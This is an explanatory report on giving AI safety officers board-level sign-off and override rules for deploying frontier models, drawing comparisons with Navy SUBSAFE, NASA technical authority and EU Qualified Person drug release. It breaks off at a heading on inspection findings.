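# Board-level authority for AI safety officers and safety sign-off on deployment decisions

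## What sign-off, override and formal risk acceptance mean

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish a policy called a safety framework, which describes how they run these tests and which results would stop a release. Someone in management then decides whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the company's executive officers "or their delegates" make the final decision.

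A proposed legal rule would take part of the deployment decision away from the executives who run the business. An AI company could not release a model, or make another decision of similar importance to safety, without sign-off, which is approval from a safety officer or safety committee with direct access to the board. If approval was refused, the company could still go ahead, but only if a named person of sufficient rank signed a statement describing the residual risk (the risk that remains once all planned safeguards are in place) and taking responsibility for it. Going ahead against a refusal or a warning is an override, and the signed statement is a formal risk acceptance.

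### The parts of the rule

The safety officer is a senior employee who assesses and challenges the company's safety risks but does not run the business that creates them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want the challenge to come from someone "whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through". They also want a person, not a committee, to own the final decision, because responsibility in a committee tends to become so spread out that no one holds it. A committee can still be useful for refusing a deployment, because it can bring more expertise and is harder to pressure than one person.

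Board-level authority means that the officer reports to the board of directors or one of its committees without going through the chief executive, and that the board protects the officer against dismissal. The right to report is worth little without that protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging the independence of outside supervisors by who can fire them and who pays their pension, and this test works just as well for an employee.

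Which decisions need approval is harder to settle. Many of the choices that shape a model's safety come before public release, the obvious point for approval. By then, staff have already decided which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Companies may also deploy a model internally, meaning that their own staff or systems use it before or without public release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies approve this than about how they approve public releases. Some researchers suspect that companies mostly have no procedure for it. A rule limited to public release would miss the earlier choices and internal use, but one covering every internal experiment would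 give the officer too much paperwork. A workable rule probably needs a short list of triggers. Rosenbacke and colleagues drew up such a list for an outside supervisor. It covers starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment.

Who may override, and what that person must write down, depends on what it means to accept a risk. In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria in advance, estimates the risk and checks the estimate against the criteria. If the risk is acceptable, the product can be released. If not, engineers add safeguards and the assessment starts again. An override occurs only when somebody wants to release the product although the risk is above the limit or has not been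 fully measured. A signature then replaces the acceptable result that the assessment has not produced.

The comparison itself is less reliable for AI. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, a public body, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires safeguards or a halt, and different developers apply them differently. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the safety margin that would allow for errors in testing. There is also no agreed way to add up risks of different kinds, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise acceptable. Some companies have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the method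 is new to AI and can give false confidence about failures that nobody imagined. An AI safety officer's sign-off therefore depends heavily on judgement, and often on limits that the officer's own employer wrote.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the written record state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and in what terms, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and, later, what happened. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning. The public summary would leave out the challengers' names so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. The record makes people answerable but does not by itself impose consequences, and Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "the name is decoration" if no consequences can follow.

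### Boards, committees and the three lines model

A company's executives run it from day to day, and its board of directors sits above them. Under the OECD's principles of corporate governance, published with the G20, the board guides strategy, selects and if necessary replaces the chief executive, and oversees risk management, including how much risk the company is willing to take. Executives can also be directors. On a one-tier board they sit alongside outside directors, whereas two-tier systems place a supervisory board of non-executives above a management board of executives. A safety officer who reports to a board chaired by the chief executive gains little independence from the chief executive. The OECD regards separating the roles of chair and chief executive as good practice, and wants enough directors to be independent of management, including on key committees.

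Boards hand detailed work to committees of directors, each with a specific task such as audit, risk or pay. Outside directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them, which is the best argument for giving them an employee who reports to them directly. But directors owe care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and the OECD asks them only to take other people's interests into account, so a board is not a public safety authority. Directors who hear a clear warning and release the model anyway may sincerely believe they are doing their duty.

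The three lines model is the usual scheme for placing a safety officer among a company's other oversight roles. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) updated it in July 2020 from the older "three lines of defense". The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their work and answers to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit. In an AI company, research leads and product managers would make up the first line, and a risk team under a chief risk officer, along with legal and compliance staff, would make up the second.

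A safety officer with the power of sign-off cannot also be fully independent of management. The role belongs to the second line, and the IIA holds that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge form part of how management decides. A company may still give them a direct line to the board, as the law requires some banks to do for their chief risk officers. Internal auditors stay independent by keeping out of management decisions, so an auditor who approved releases could no longer audit those approvals.

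Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) *Standard 2600*, in its 2017 wording, a chief auditor who concludes that management may have accepted too much risk must raise the matter with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The auditor is not responsible for resolving it. According to Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, the 2024 standards also require auditors to agree with the board on how to document and communicate any risk acceptance that exceeds the company's risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to tolerate. In the IIA (2024) glossary, "board" can also mean a committee to which the full board has delegated the task.

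### Auditing the sign-off

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) applied the three lines model to AI companies and argued that they should set up the third line, an audit unit that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, typically to its audit committee. The auditors could identify risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the current risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledged that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can spot bad practice. The three lines model is common among large companies, but as of 2023 there seemed to be no good study of whether it reduces risk, and critics complain that putting several groups in charge leaves nobody responsible.

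In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what an internal audit team would do, partly to help companies meet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They distinguish audits of the model, audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and audits of governance, which cover sign-off. In a governance audit, the team would examine release gates (points that a model cannot pass without approval), how staff escalate disputes, and the controls on overrides. A release without a required safety sign-off is one of their examples of an event that should trigger an unscheduled review.

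Under the suggested tests, auditors would read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee and look for any release that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. They would also look for decisions that the safety framework halted or changed. Finally, they would check cryptographically that the model the company shipped is the one its staff tested, which matters for sign-off because an approval covers only the version that the officer saw.

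Governance audits are cheap because they consist mostly of interviews and reading, but they can miss problems in how a company actually operates. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies on file, yet attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not patched. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, while the industry releases a major model roughly every 110 days, by the same paper's figure. Directors can use an audit to judge whether a past override was proper, but it would come too late to help them settle a dispute about a launch a week away.

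### Four strengths of safety role

Safety officers with the same title can have very different powers, as a hypothetical case illustrates. A company has a model ready for release, and staff have finished all but one of the dangerous-capability tests its safety framework calls for. The remaining test, which measures how much the model would help an attacker break into corporate networks, needs another twelve days, but a competitor will launch a similar model in seven. The chief executive wants to launch first, and the safety officer wants to wait.

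If the officer can only advise, their influence depends entirely on how much the chief executive respects them. The chief executive can hear the objection, or skip the meeting, and release the model anyway. Nobody has to write anything down, so the only record may be an email and the memories of whoever was in the room. If the test later comes back with bad results, the company can claim that it weighed the concern carefully, and no outsider can check.

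An officer has somewhat more authority if management must answer their advice in writing. The chief executive still decides alone but must give reasons, for example that related tests came back low and the company will switch off the model's network tools until the last result is in. Both the warning and the reply are kept on file. Having to write the reply may change the decision, because a reason like "our competitor launches on Thursday" looks weak in writing, but it may also produce only a well-written excuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that when staff log a challenge after the fact, the record proves that the company heard the dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

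Under the proposed rule, the officer can refuse sign-off, and only a higher-ranking person can override the refusal, by accepting the risk. This reverses the default, so the model stays unreleased if nobody acts. To release it, someone above the officer must sign a statement acknowledging that the network-attack test is unfinished, describing the possible harm and the safeguards in place, and accepting the remaining risk. The refusal and the acceptance both go on file, with names and dates.

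The effect of requiring formal risk acceptance depends greatly on who may sign it. If the chief executive may sign, the person with the strongest reason to launch also accepts the risk, and in practice this may differ little from a duty to reply to the safety officer in writing. If only the board's safety committee may sign, a few directors have to meet within the week, read the evidence and put their own names to the release. There is a fair case for allowing overrides, since officers make mistakes and an unfinished test may be minor. But much of the risk falls on people outside the company who have not agreed to accept it.

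Finally, the rules may allow nobody in the company to override the officer's refusal. The model is then held for twelve days, even if the chief executive and the directors disagree, and the file contains the officer's reasons, the test result and the eventual approval or second refusal. Protection against dismissal matters most here, since replacing the officer is the only way left inside the company to get around the decision. The drawback is that nobody can correct an officer who is too cautious. An officer who knows that a refusal is final may also hesitate to refuse over one late test, and a company that fears this power has a strong reason to appoint someone who will not use it.

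Job titles and organisation charts seldom show which of these arrangements a company has. An assessment of any company or industry with a safety sign-off needs to establish who can refuse, who can override the refusal, who sees the record, and what happened when there was pressure to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish much of this in a governance map showing who holds each power, who can override it and which body must be told of the override. Only a history, or at least an observed test, can show how an arrangement works under pressure. They regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". The number of refusals is also weak evidence, because a high number can mean a vigilant officer or careless engineers. They would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to refuse.

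## Independent engineering approval in the US Navy and at NASA

Engineers in the US Navy have held a strong form of safety sign-off since 1963, and NASA adopted a looser version after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Both organisations have decades of cases in which someone objected to the scheduled departure of a submarine or spacecraft. But neither has shareholders or a board of directors, so their experience is a poor guide to how a company's directors would treat a safety officer.

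### The loss of USS Thresher and the SUBSAFE programme

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to a congressional committee, describes what the Navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul the shipyard checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the checks did not delay the submarine, and 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate more than 400 joints could have been bad. One or more probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice in the air pipes stopped the crew from emptying the ballast tanks fast enough to rise. No certification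 rule yet required anyone to keep the submarine in port because of the test results.

Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It aims only to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull stays watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, the Navy identifies the structures and systems that matter for those two purposes and applies the SUBSAFE rules only to them. The people who approve the work therefore face fairly definite questions, such as whether a pipe is made of the right alloy or a weld passed its test. An AI safety officer would seldom have questions as clear as these.

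Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, divides authority over submarines among three separate groups. A programme manager runs the construction or overhaul of a submarine and is responsible for its cost and schedule. The technical authority consists of engineers outside the manager's chain of command who are responsible for the safety requirements, and only they can grant exceptions. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does the work, including shipyards, contractors and headquarters itself.

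Each engineer in the technical authority holds a warrant, a formal grant of power over one technical area, and answers personally for decisions made under it. When a part falls short of the standard, the warrant holder identifies the risk and decides whether to approve a waiver. The programme manager cannot approve one. A manager who is running late may choose the quickest repair that either meets the requirements or has an exception approved by the warrant holder, so the manager still runs the project. Waivers are kept from managers because someone with a delivery date to meet is badly placed to judge how much safety margin to give up. Another admiral, Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, listed cost and schedule pressure among the reasons the Navy spends so much on checking compliance.

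Certification requires objective quality evidence, the Navy's term for the weld forms, test results and other records that workers sign as they do the job. Without these records, the Navy cannot certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. The contractor and a government supervisor both state that the work complies, and auditors check a sample of the records and of the installed equipment. The programme manager then assembles a package for the technical authority and the safety office to review, and presents it to a certifying official with representatives of both in the room. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. Before approving sea trials, the official must address any dissent and confirm that all of them agree. Unrestricted operation requires a second review. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must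 document the work and restore the system to its certified condition.

The certifying official is a senior officer on the submarine side of the organisation, not the head of the safety office. For a new submarine, it is the executive in charge of submarine programmes. The safety office and the engineers can block a submarine, but the people responsible for delivering it still decide whether to send it to sea.

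The Navy had to work to keep these rules strict. It ordered a review of SUBSAFE in 1984 and made the safety and quality office independent only in 1985, more than twenty years after Thresher. Reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy's own nuclear propulsion organisation, Naval Reactors, doubts that safety needs a separate office, and had dropped its own. Its director, Admiral Frank Bowman, testified at the same 2003 hearing, in a statement published by SpaceRef, that he had once told a group of safety specialists of plans to put them out of their jobs, because line managers should do what is right without specialists to remind them. Engineers at Naval Reactors still had a veto. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange (2003), a joint study of the two organisations, found that critical decisions there needed the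 agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager.

### The record of submarine losses

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy has never established exactly what sank it, but Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented. Naval Sea Systems Command has since repeated that no certified submarine has been lost.

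At one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 21 more submarines between 1963 and the end of 2026. That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's benefit, because the older rate includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s and accidents in wartime. The years after 1945 are a fairer baseline. The Navy lost USS Cochino in 1949, USS Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher in 1963, which is three submarines in 17.6 years, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost about 11 more by now.

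Three accidents are too few to fix a rate with any confidence, even though one loss against an expected 11 looks decisive. If the true rate had never changed and the four losses since 1945 fell at random over the 81 years, the chance of at least three falling in the first 17.6 years would be about 3 per cent. Counting Thresher is also a little unfair, because the Navy started SUBSAFE in response to that accident, and any period that ends with a disaster will look dangerous. Without Thresher, two of the three remaining losses came before the programme, and the chance of at least two falling that early is about 12 per cent. The accident rate probably did fall, but the evidence is much less conclusive than a comparison of 16 losses against one would suggest.

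The loss figures also cannot establish that SUBSAFE caused the decline. Cochino sank after a battery explosion and fires, and Stickleback after a collision with a surface ship, and SUBSAFE is not aimed at either kind of accident. Over the same decades, the Navy also replaced its diesel submarines with nuclear ones, improved submarine design and training, and reduced the number of submarines it operated. More specific evidence provides better support for SUBSAFE. The loss of Thresher exposed faults in pipes, ballast systems and inspection, SUBSAFE targeted those faults, and no certified submarine has since sunk because of them.

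### Falsified steel tests at the Bradken foundry

The Navy's system relies on signed records being true, but for more than thirty years many of the records on hull steel were false. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, later owned by Bradken, that cast steel for submarine hulls. According to AP's *Metallurgist Gets 2.5 Years for Faking Tests on Sub Parts*, Thomas falsified strength and toughness results for about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy from 1985 to 2017. The Kent Reporter put the number of affected batches at 240 and reported no evidence that Bradken's managers knew. A colleague in the laboratory noticed altered test cards in 2017.

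Bradken paid about $10.9 million to settle the civil case, according to the Department of Justice. In February 2022, a judge sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison. By then the Navy had spent $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts, Fox News reported.

The approvals failed here even though the people giving them were independent. A warrant holder or auditor who read the foundry's file would have found complete paperwork with the right signature, and every later approval relied on that paperwork. Only someone who retested the steel, or looked closely at how the laboratory worked, could have caught the fraud. An AI safety officer who approves a model based on test results from the team that built it would be in much the same position. The cryptographic check that Gomez and colleagues propose would confirm that the company tested the model it is releasing,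 but not that staff reported the results honestly. The Navy lost no submarine to the bad castings, presumably because the hulls were stronger than they needed to be, so a long run without accidents does not prove that the approvals were sound.

### Challenger, Columbia and the origin of NASA's technical authority

NASA had no separate technical authority when it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch, because the forecast was for a freezing night and they had no evidence that the rubber seals in the booster joints would work below 53 °F. NASA's booster managers disputed the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and during it one told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.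 The managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers, and one of them signed a statement in favour of launching. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know of the engineers' objection. No safety representative had taken part in the call. A named person had signed the document, as a formal risk acceptance requires, but it did not mention that the engineers still disagreed. Engineers also testified that they normally had to show a launch was safe, but during the call they felt they had to prove it was not.

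Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Shuttles had shed foam on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. Some engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people.

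The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that shuttle managers and engineers had been overconfident and often bureaucratic, and that little of a once robust safety programme remained. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system that the Rogers Commission had criticised. The board recommended an independent technical authority, responsible for technical requirements and every waiver to them. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in a report by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board had studied the Navy's submarine programmes as models, and its recommendation applied the Navy's division of power to spaceflight.

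NASA set up such an authority in its chief engineer's office. A task group that reviewed the changes judged in a 2005 report, carried by SpaceRef, that this met the intent of the recommendation because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. NASA later split the role among three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters.

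NASA's separation is less complete than the Navy's. Under its *Technical Authority Process*, the programme manager must in some cases agree to the engineering authority's appointment, and the same engineer can also manage systems engineering for the project. NASA considers this compatible with the principle that nobody should grade their own work, provided that certain safeguards are in place. It is a weak point by Rosenbacke and colleagues' test of who can fire the supervisor, because a manager with a say in the appointment may prefer an engineer who is easy to work with.

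### NASA's rules on crew risk and formal dissent

Under NASA's current rules for spaceflight programmes, when a decision leaves residual risk to a crew, the relevant technical authorities must concur on the technical merits and agree that the risk is acceptable. The people who will bear the risk must also consent to it, and the programme, project or operations manager then formally accepts it. An older version of NASA's safety policy also required consent from someone in the risk takers' own chain of supervision, because astronauts might be reluctant to refuse a risk when they should. The later version asks managers to base their acceptance on explicit assumptions and objective evidence, in effect a safety case.

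The manager's signature follows the engineers' agreement and does not replace it. If the engineers will not agree, the manager has to take the dispute to a higher level. The astronauts' consent would be hard to copy in AI, because the people most exposed to a dangerous model may be members of the public who have never heard of it.

NASA employees who disagree with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. NASA (2023) defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the employee judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The two sides jointly write down the agreed facts, their positions and their recommendations, and a more senior manager decides. Anyone still dissatisfied can appeal again, if necessary to the NASA administrator, who heads the agency. The technical authorities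 are responsible for guiding the dispute through these steps. Because the record includes both cases, it should prevent a repeat of what happened before the Challenger launch, when senior managers learned only the winning side's conclusion.

### The 2006 launch of STS-121

NASA's most public override came in June 2006, before it adopted the current wording of these rules. The shuttle Discovery was due to fly STS-121, the second mission since the loss of Columbia. NASA had removed two large pieces of foam from the fuel tank after one of them shed a chunk on the previous flight. Smaller foam coverings, called ice-frost ramps, remained over the brackets that held pipes to the tank. A new ramp design did worse in the wind tunnel than the old one, so managers decided to fly with the old ramps while work continued.

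NASA's engineers rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic" on the agency's risk matrix, which plots likelihood against severity and is similar to the one the US military uses. The rating meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more. If "probable" means an even chance over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7 per cent on any one flight and about 11 per cent over 17 flights. Discovery would be the first shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

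Before a launch, senior managers sign a certificate of flight readiness. For the shuttle mission STS-121, the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both crossed out the words saying that they concurred. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, published the notes they wrote instead. Scolese wrote "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" and O'Connor wrote much the same, but both added that they would not appeal, because a damaged shuttle could still reach orbit and its crew could shelter in the International Space Station until a second shuttle came for them. A combined propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also called the risk from the ramps unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

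Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. He disagreed with the engineers' rating and thought the crew was not at direct risk. He also faced a deadline, because NASA needed the remaining shuttle flights to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010. He openly called the launch a programmatic risk, and said it would be time to end the programme if NASA had another major accident launching a shuttle.

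O'Connor explained the apparent contradiction in a second article by Harwood, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006). He thought the shuttle programme should not accept a risk in that category, but an administrator with a wider view of the agency could. An objection would normally have led to another review at a higher level, but Griffin attended this one and formally accepted the risk there.

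In many ways this is how an override should work. Two senior officials refused in writing, the head of the agency heard them and took responsibility by name, and the public learned about it within days. But the certificate records their objections and not Griffin's reasons for launching, which he gave at a press briefing (SpaceRef, *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)*, 2006). A full formal risk acceptance would have put those reasons above his signature.

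The case for launching also had a weakness, because the rescue shuttle would have flown with the same ramps and NASA would have had no time to change them. O'Connor admitted that sending it would be a hard decision. The risk to the crew was therefore lower than the risk to the vehicle, but it depended partly on the same foam. Discovery flew in July 2006 and landed safely. This does little to settle who was right, because even if the engineers' rating was correct, any single flight had a better than 99 per cent chance of escaping catastrophic damage from the ramps.

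### The Starliner crew flight

NASA had had technical authorities for almost twenty years when it launched two astronauts on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024. Boeing had flown the capsule twice without a crew, and thrusters had failed both times. Tests before the first flight had suggested that the thrusters could get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crew flight without resolving the heating problem. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators concluded that this decision had the effect of "mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact" of the risk.

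Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station, and it temporarily could not move forward. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of them and docked safely. Over the following weeks, NASA and Boeing argued about whether the two astronauts could ride the capsule home. Some people the investigators interviewed felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers had described the same reversal after Challenger. Others recalled shouting in meetings, and one compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* added that colleagues had berated safety engineers on muted microphones.

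The cautious side won, and NASA brought Starliner back empty. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Starliner landed safely, but another thruster failed during its return, leaving only one working thruster for that direction of control. The investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard.

Outside observers first judged the Starliner mission by how it ended. Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that advises the agency and Congress, commended NASA's handling of the mission in its annual report for 2024. The investigation that NASA published in February 2026, based on 66 interviews, was much harsher. It traced the problems to NASA's hands-off contract, poor systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture in NASA's commercial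 crew programme of taking more risk to get two working suppliers. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme had been within six months of a planned launch date. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware.

NASA now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The safety panel thinks NASA should have declared a mishap or a high-visibility close call soon after docking, because that would have made clear who had authority over the return. Isaacman blamed the delay on concern for the programme's reputation. If managers can decide whether an incident counts as serious, they can avoid the procedures that a serious incident would trigger. AI companies that class their own incidents would face the same temptation.

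The panel's annual report for 2025, which NASA summarised in February 2026, listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Spaceflight Now (2026) reported that by June, NASA had clarified roles during a mission, and that NASA and Boeing had each changed some of their leaders. The next Starliner flight, which was to carry no crew, still had no firm date.

### The Artemis II heat shield

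A second dispute ended with NASA flying a crew on hardware it knew was flawed. In 2022 the Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with pieces missing from the charred surface of its heat shield. Engineers traced the damage to the capsule's return path, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, skipped out and came in again. Gas had built up inside the shield material and cracked it. The shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, was nearly identical. NASA kept it rather than replace it, arguing that a new manufacturing process would bring its own uncertainties, and changed the return path so that the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the damage.

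Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, called the plan "crazy" and spent months trying to change the minds of NASA's leaders. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that reviewed the damage. He agreed that NASA would not want to give its astronauts this shield, but believed the agency understood the problem well enough to fly (Wattles, 2026, *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw*). Reid Wiseman, the mission's commander, said publicly that the shield would be safe if the crew kept to the new path.

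Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. NASA's analysis, published in October, found nine spots where charred material had come away, compared with 103 on Artemis I. This is better evidence for the decision than the safe landing alone, because the engineers had explained beforehand why the new path would reduce the damage. But it was one flight, and Camarda had objected partly because he thought NASA should have fixed the shield in the years it had available. NASA had already decided to change the design for later missions.

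## Release of medicines by a Qualified Person or quality unit

In the European Union, a specialist called the Qualified Person must certify every batch of a medicine (the quantity from one production run), and no executive can release a batch without that certificate. This rule is stricter than NASA's practice, which let administrators overrule their engineers partly because every launch required a new judgement about risk. The stricter rule is possible because a medicines factory makes the same product repeatedly, and its staff check each batch against limits that a regulator approved before the first sale.

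Before a company may sell a medicine, a regulator must review the evidence that it works and is acceptably safe, and grant a marketing authorisation. The authorisation settles how the company will make the medicine and contains its specification, which lists the tests that every batch must pass and the limits for each. When certifying a batch, the Qualified Person decides only whether it matches what the regulator approved.

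### Training and duties of the Qualified Person

Article 48 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person available at all times (EUR-Lex, 2019, consolidated text). Under article 49, candidates normally need a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related subject. They also need two years of practical work testing medicines at licensed manufacturers, though a longer degree can reduce this to as little as six months.

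The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's manufacturing guide, describes three steps for releasing a batch. Staff first check how the factory made and tested it. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch, and the company may move it into saleable stock only after that. Until then the batch stays in quarantine, where physical barriers or computer controls prevent anyone from shipping it.

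The annex lists 21 things the Qualified Person must ensure before signing. For example, the test results must meet the specification, the production records must be complete, and any investigation of an odd result must have gone far enough to support a decision. The Qualified Person may delegate all of this checking and will have to rely on the company's quality system, which the annex permits as long as they keep making sure the system is reliable. They must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturing licence allows the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register.

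The register entry must state that the batch complies, and inspectors can ask to see it for at least five years. The certificate is a first-person statement with a name, a signature and a date. When several factories work on one batch, a Qualified Person at each can sign for that factory's part, but they must agree in writing who is responsible for what. This partly avoids the diffuse responsibility that Rosenbacke and colleagues see in committees.

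The legal duty falls on the Qualified Person personally. Article 52 requires member states to enforce it through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allows them to suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The risk of being barred from the job is a strong reason not to sign a doubtful certificate. But the article does not require states to publish disciplinary cases, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often Qualified Persons are punished.

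The role is less independent than its power suggests. The Qualified Person usually works for the manufacturer, and an owner with the right qualifications may act as their own Qualified Person. The legal articles on the role don't give the Qualified Person access to the board or protection against dismissal. They require the manufacturer to give the Qualified Person the means to do the job, and to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly, so a company that fires its Qualified Person for refusing a batch can expect an inspector to ask about it. The Qualified Person has very strong sign-off power without any board-level authority, because that power comes from the law and the company's licence.

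### The US quality unit

American law gives the same decision to a department. Section 211.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019), requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished products. The unit also reviews production records and makes sure that any errors have been fully investigated. The later paragraphs of the rule, in FindLaw's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, require the unit to approve the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's strength, quality or purity, and to have its own duties in writing.

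The section does not require a particular degree, and it does not make any one member of the unit personally responsible for certifying a batch. This makes it easier for a company to cover for illness or a resignation. It also gives senior managers more freedom to choose who approves a batch, and leaves that person with no special professional status to lose.

### One failed batch under both systems

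Suppose a company's specification requires each tablet to contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the labelled dose, and the laboratory measures 93 per cent in a new batch. A wholesaler is waiting for delivery. Under either system, staff keep the batch in the warehouse and look for a laboratory mistake, such as a badly calibrated instrument. If they can prove one, they may discard the result and repeat the test. They may not keep testing until a sample passes, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls "testing into compliance".

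If the result of 93 per cent stands, the European Qualified Person has no discretion to certify the batch, because the European Commission allows certification after an unexpected deviation only if the batch still meets its registered specifications. If a mixer had run ten minutes too long but the tablets passed every test, the Qualified Person could investigate, conclude that the effect was negligible and sign. The chief executive cannot sign instead, and a second Qualified Person would be bound by the same rule. The company could ask the regulator to widen the specification, but it would have to justify the change for the product in general, not just for this batch.

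In the United States, the quality unit must reject a batch that fails its specification. The company has to investigate why it failed and whether the same fault affected other batches. It may rework the tablets if it has an approved way to do so, but they must then pass the same tests as any other batch. Neither this system nor the Qualified Person system has a procedure for an executive to accept the risk of selling weak tablets.

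Europe makes a narrow exception for some cell-based therapies. A manufacturer may have only one dose for a dying patient, made from that patient's own cells, and the dose may narrowly fail a test. If the patient faces serious immediate danger and the alternatives are poor, the treating doctor can still request it. The manufacturer must explain the risks to the doctor and record that the doctor accepted them. This is a formal acceptance of risk, but by someone who is responsible for the patient and does not sell the product. The exception also suggests that even medicines regulators will not insist on refusing a product when the patient might die without it.

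### Inspection findings and the Ranbaxy case

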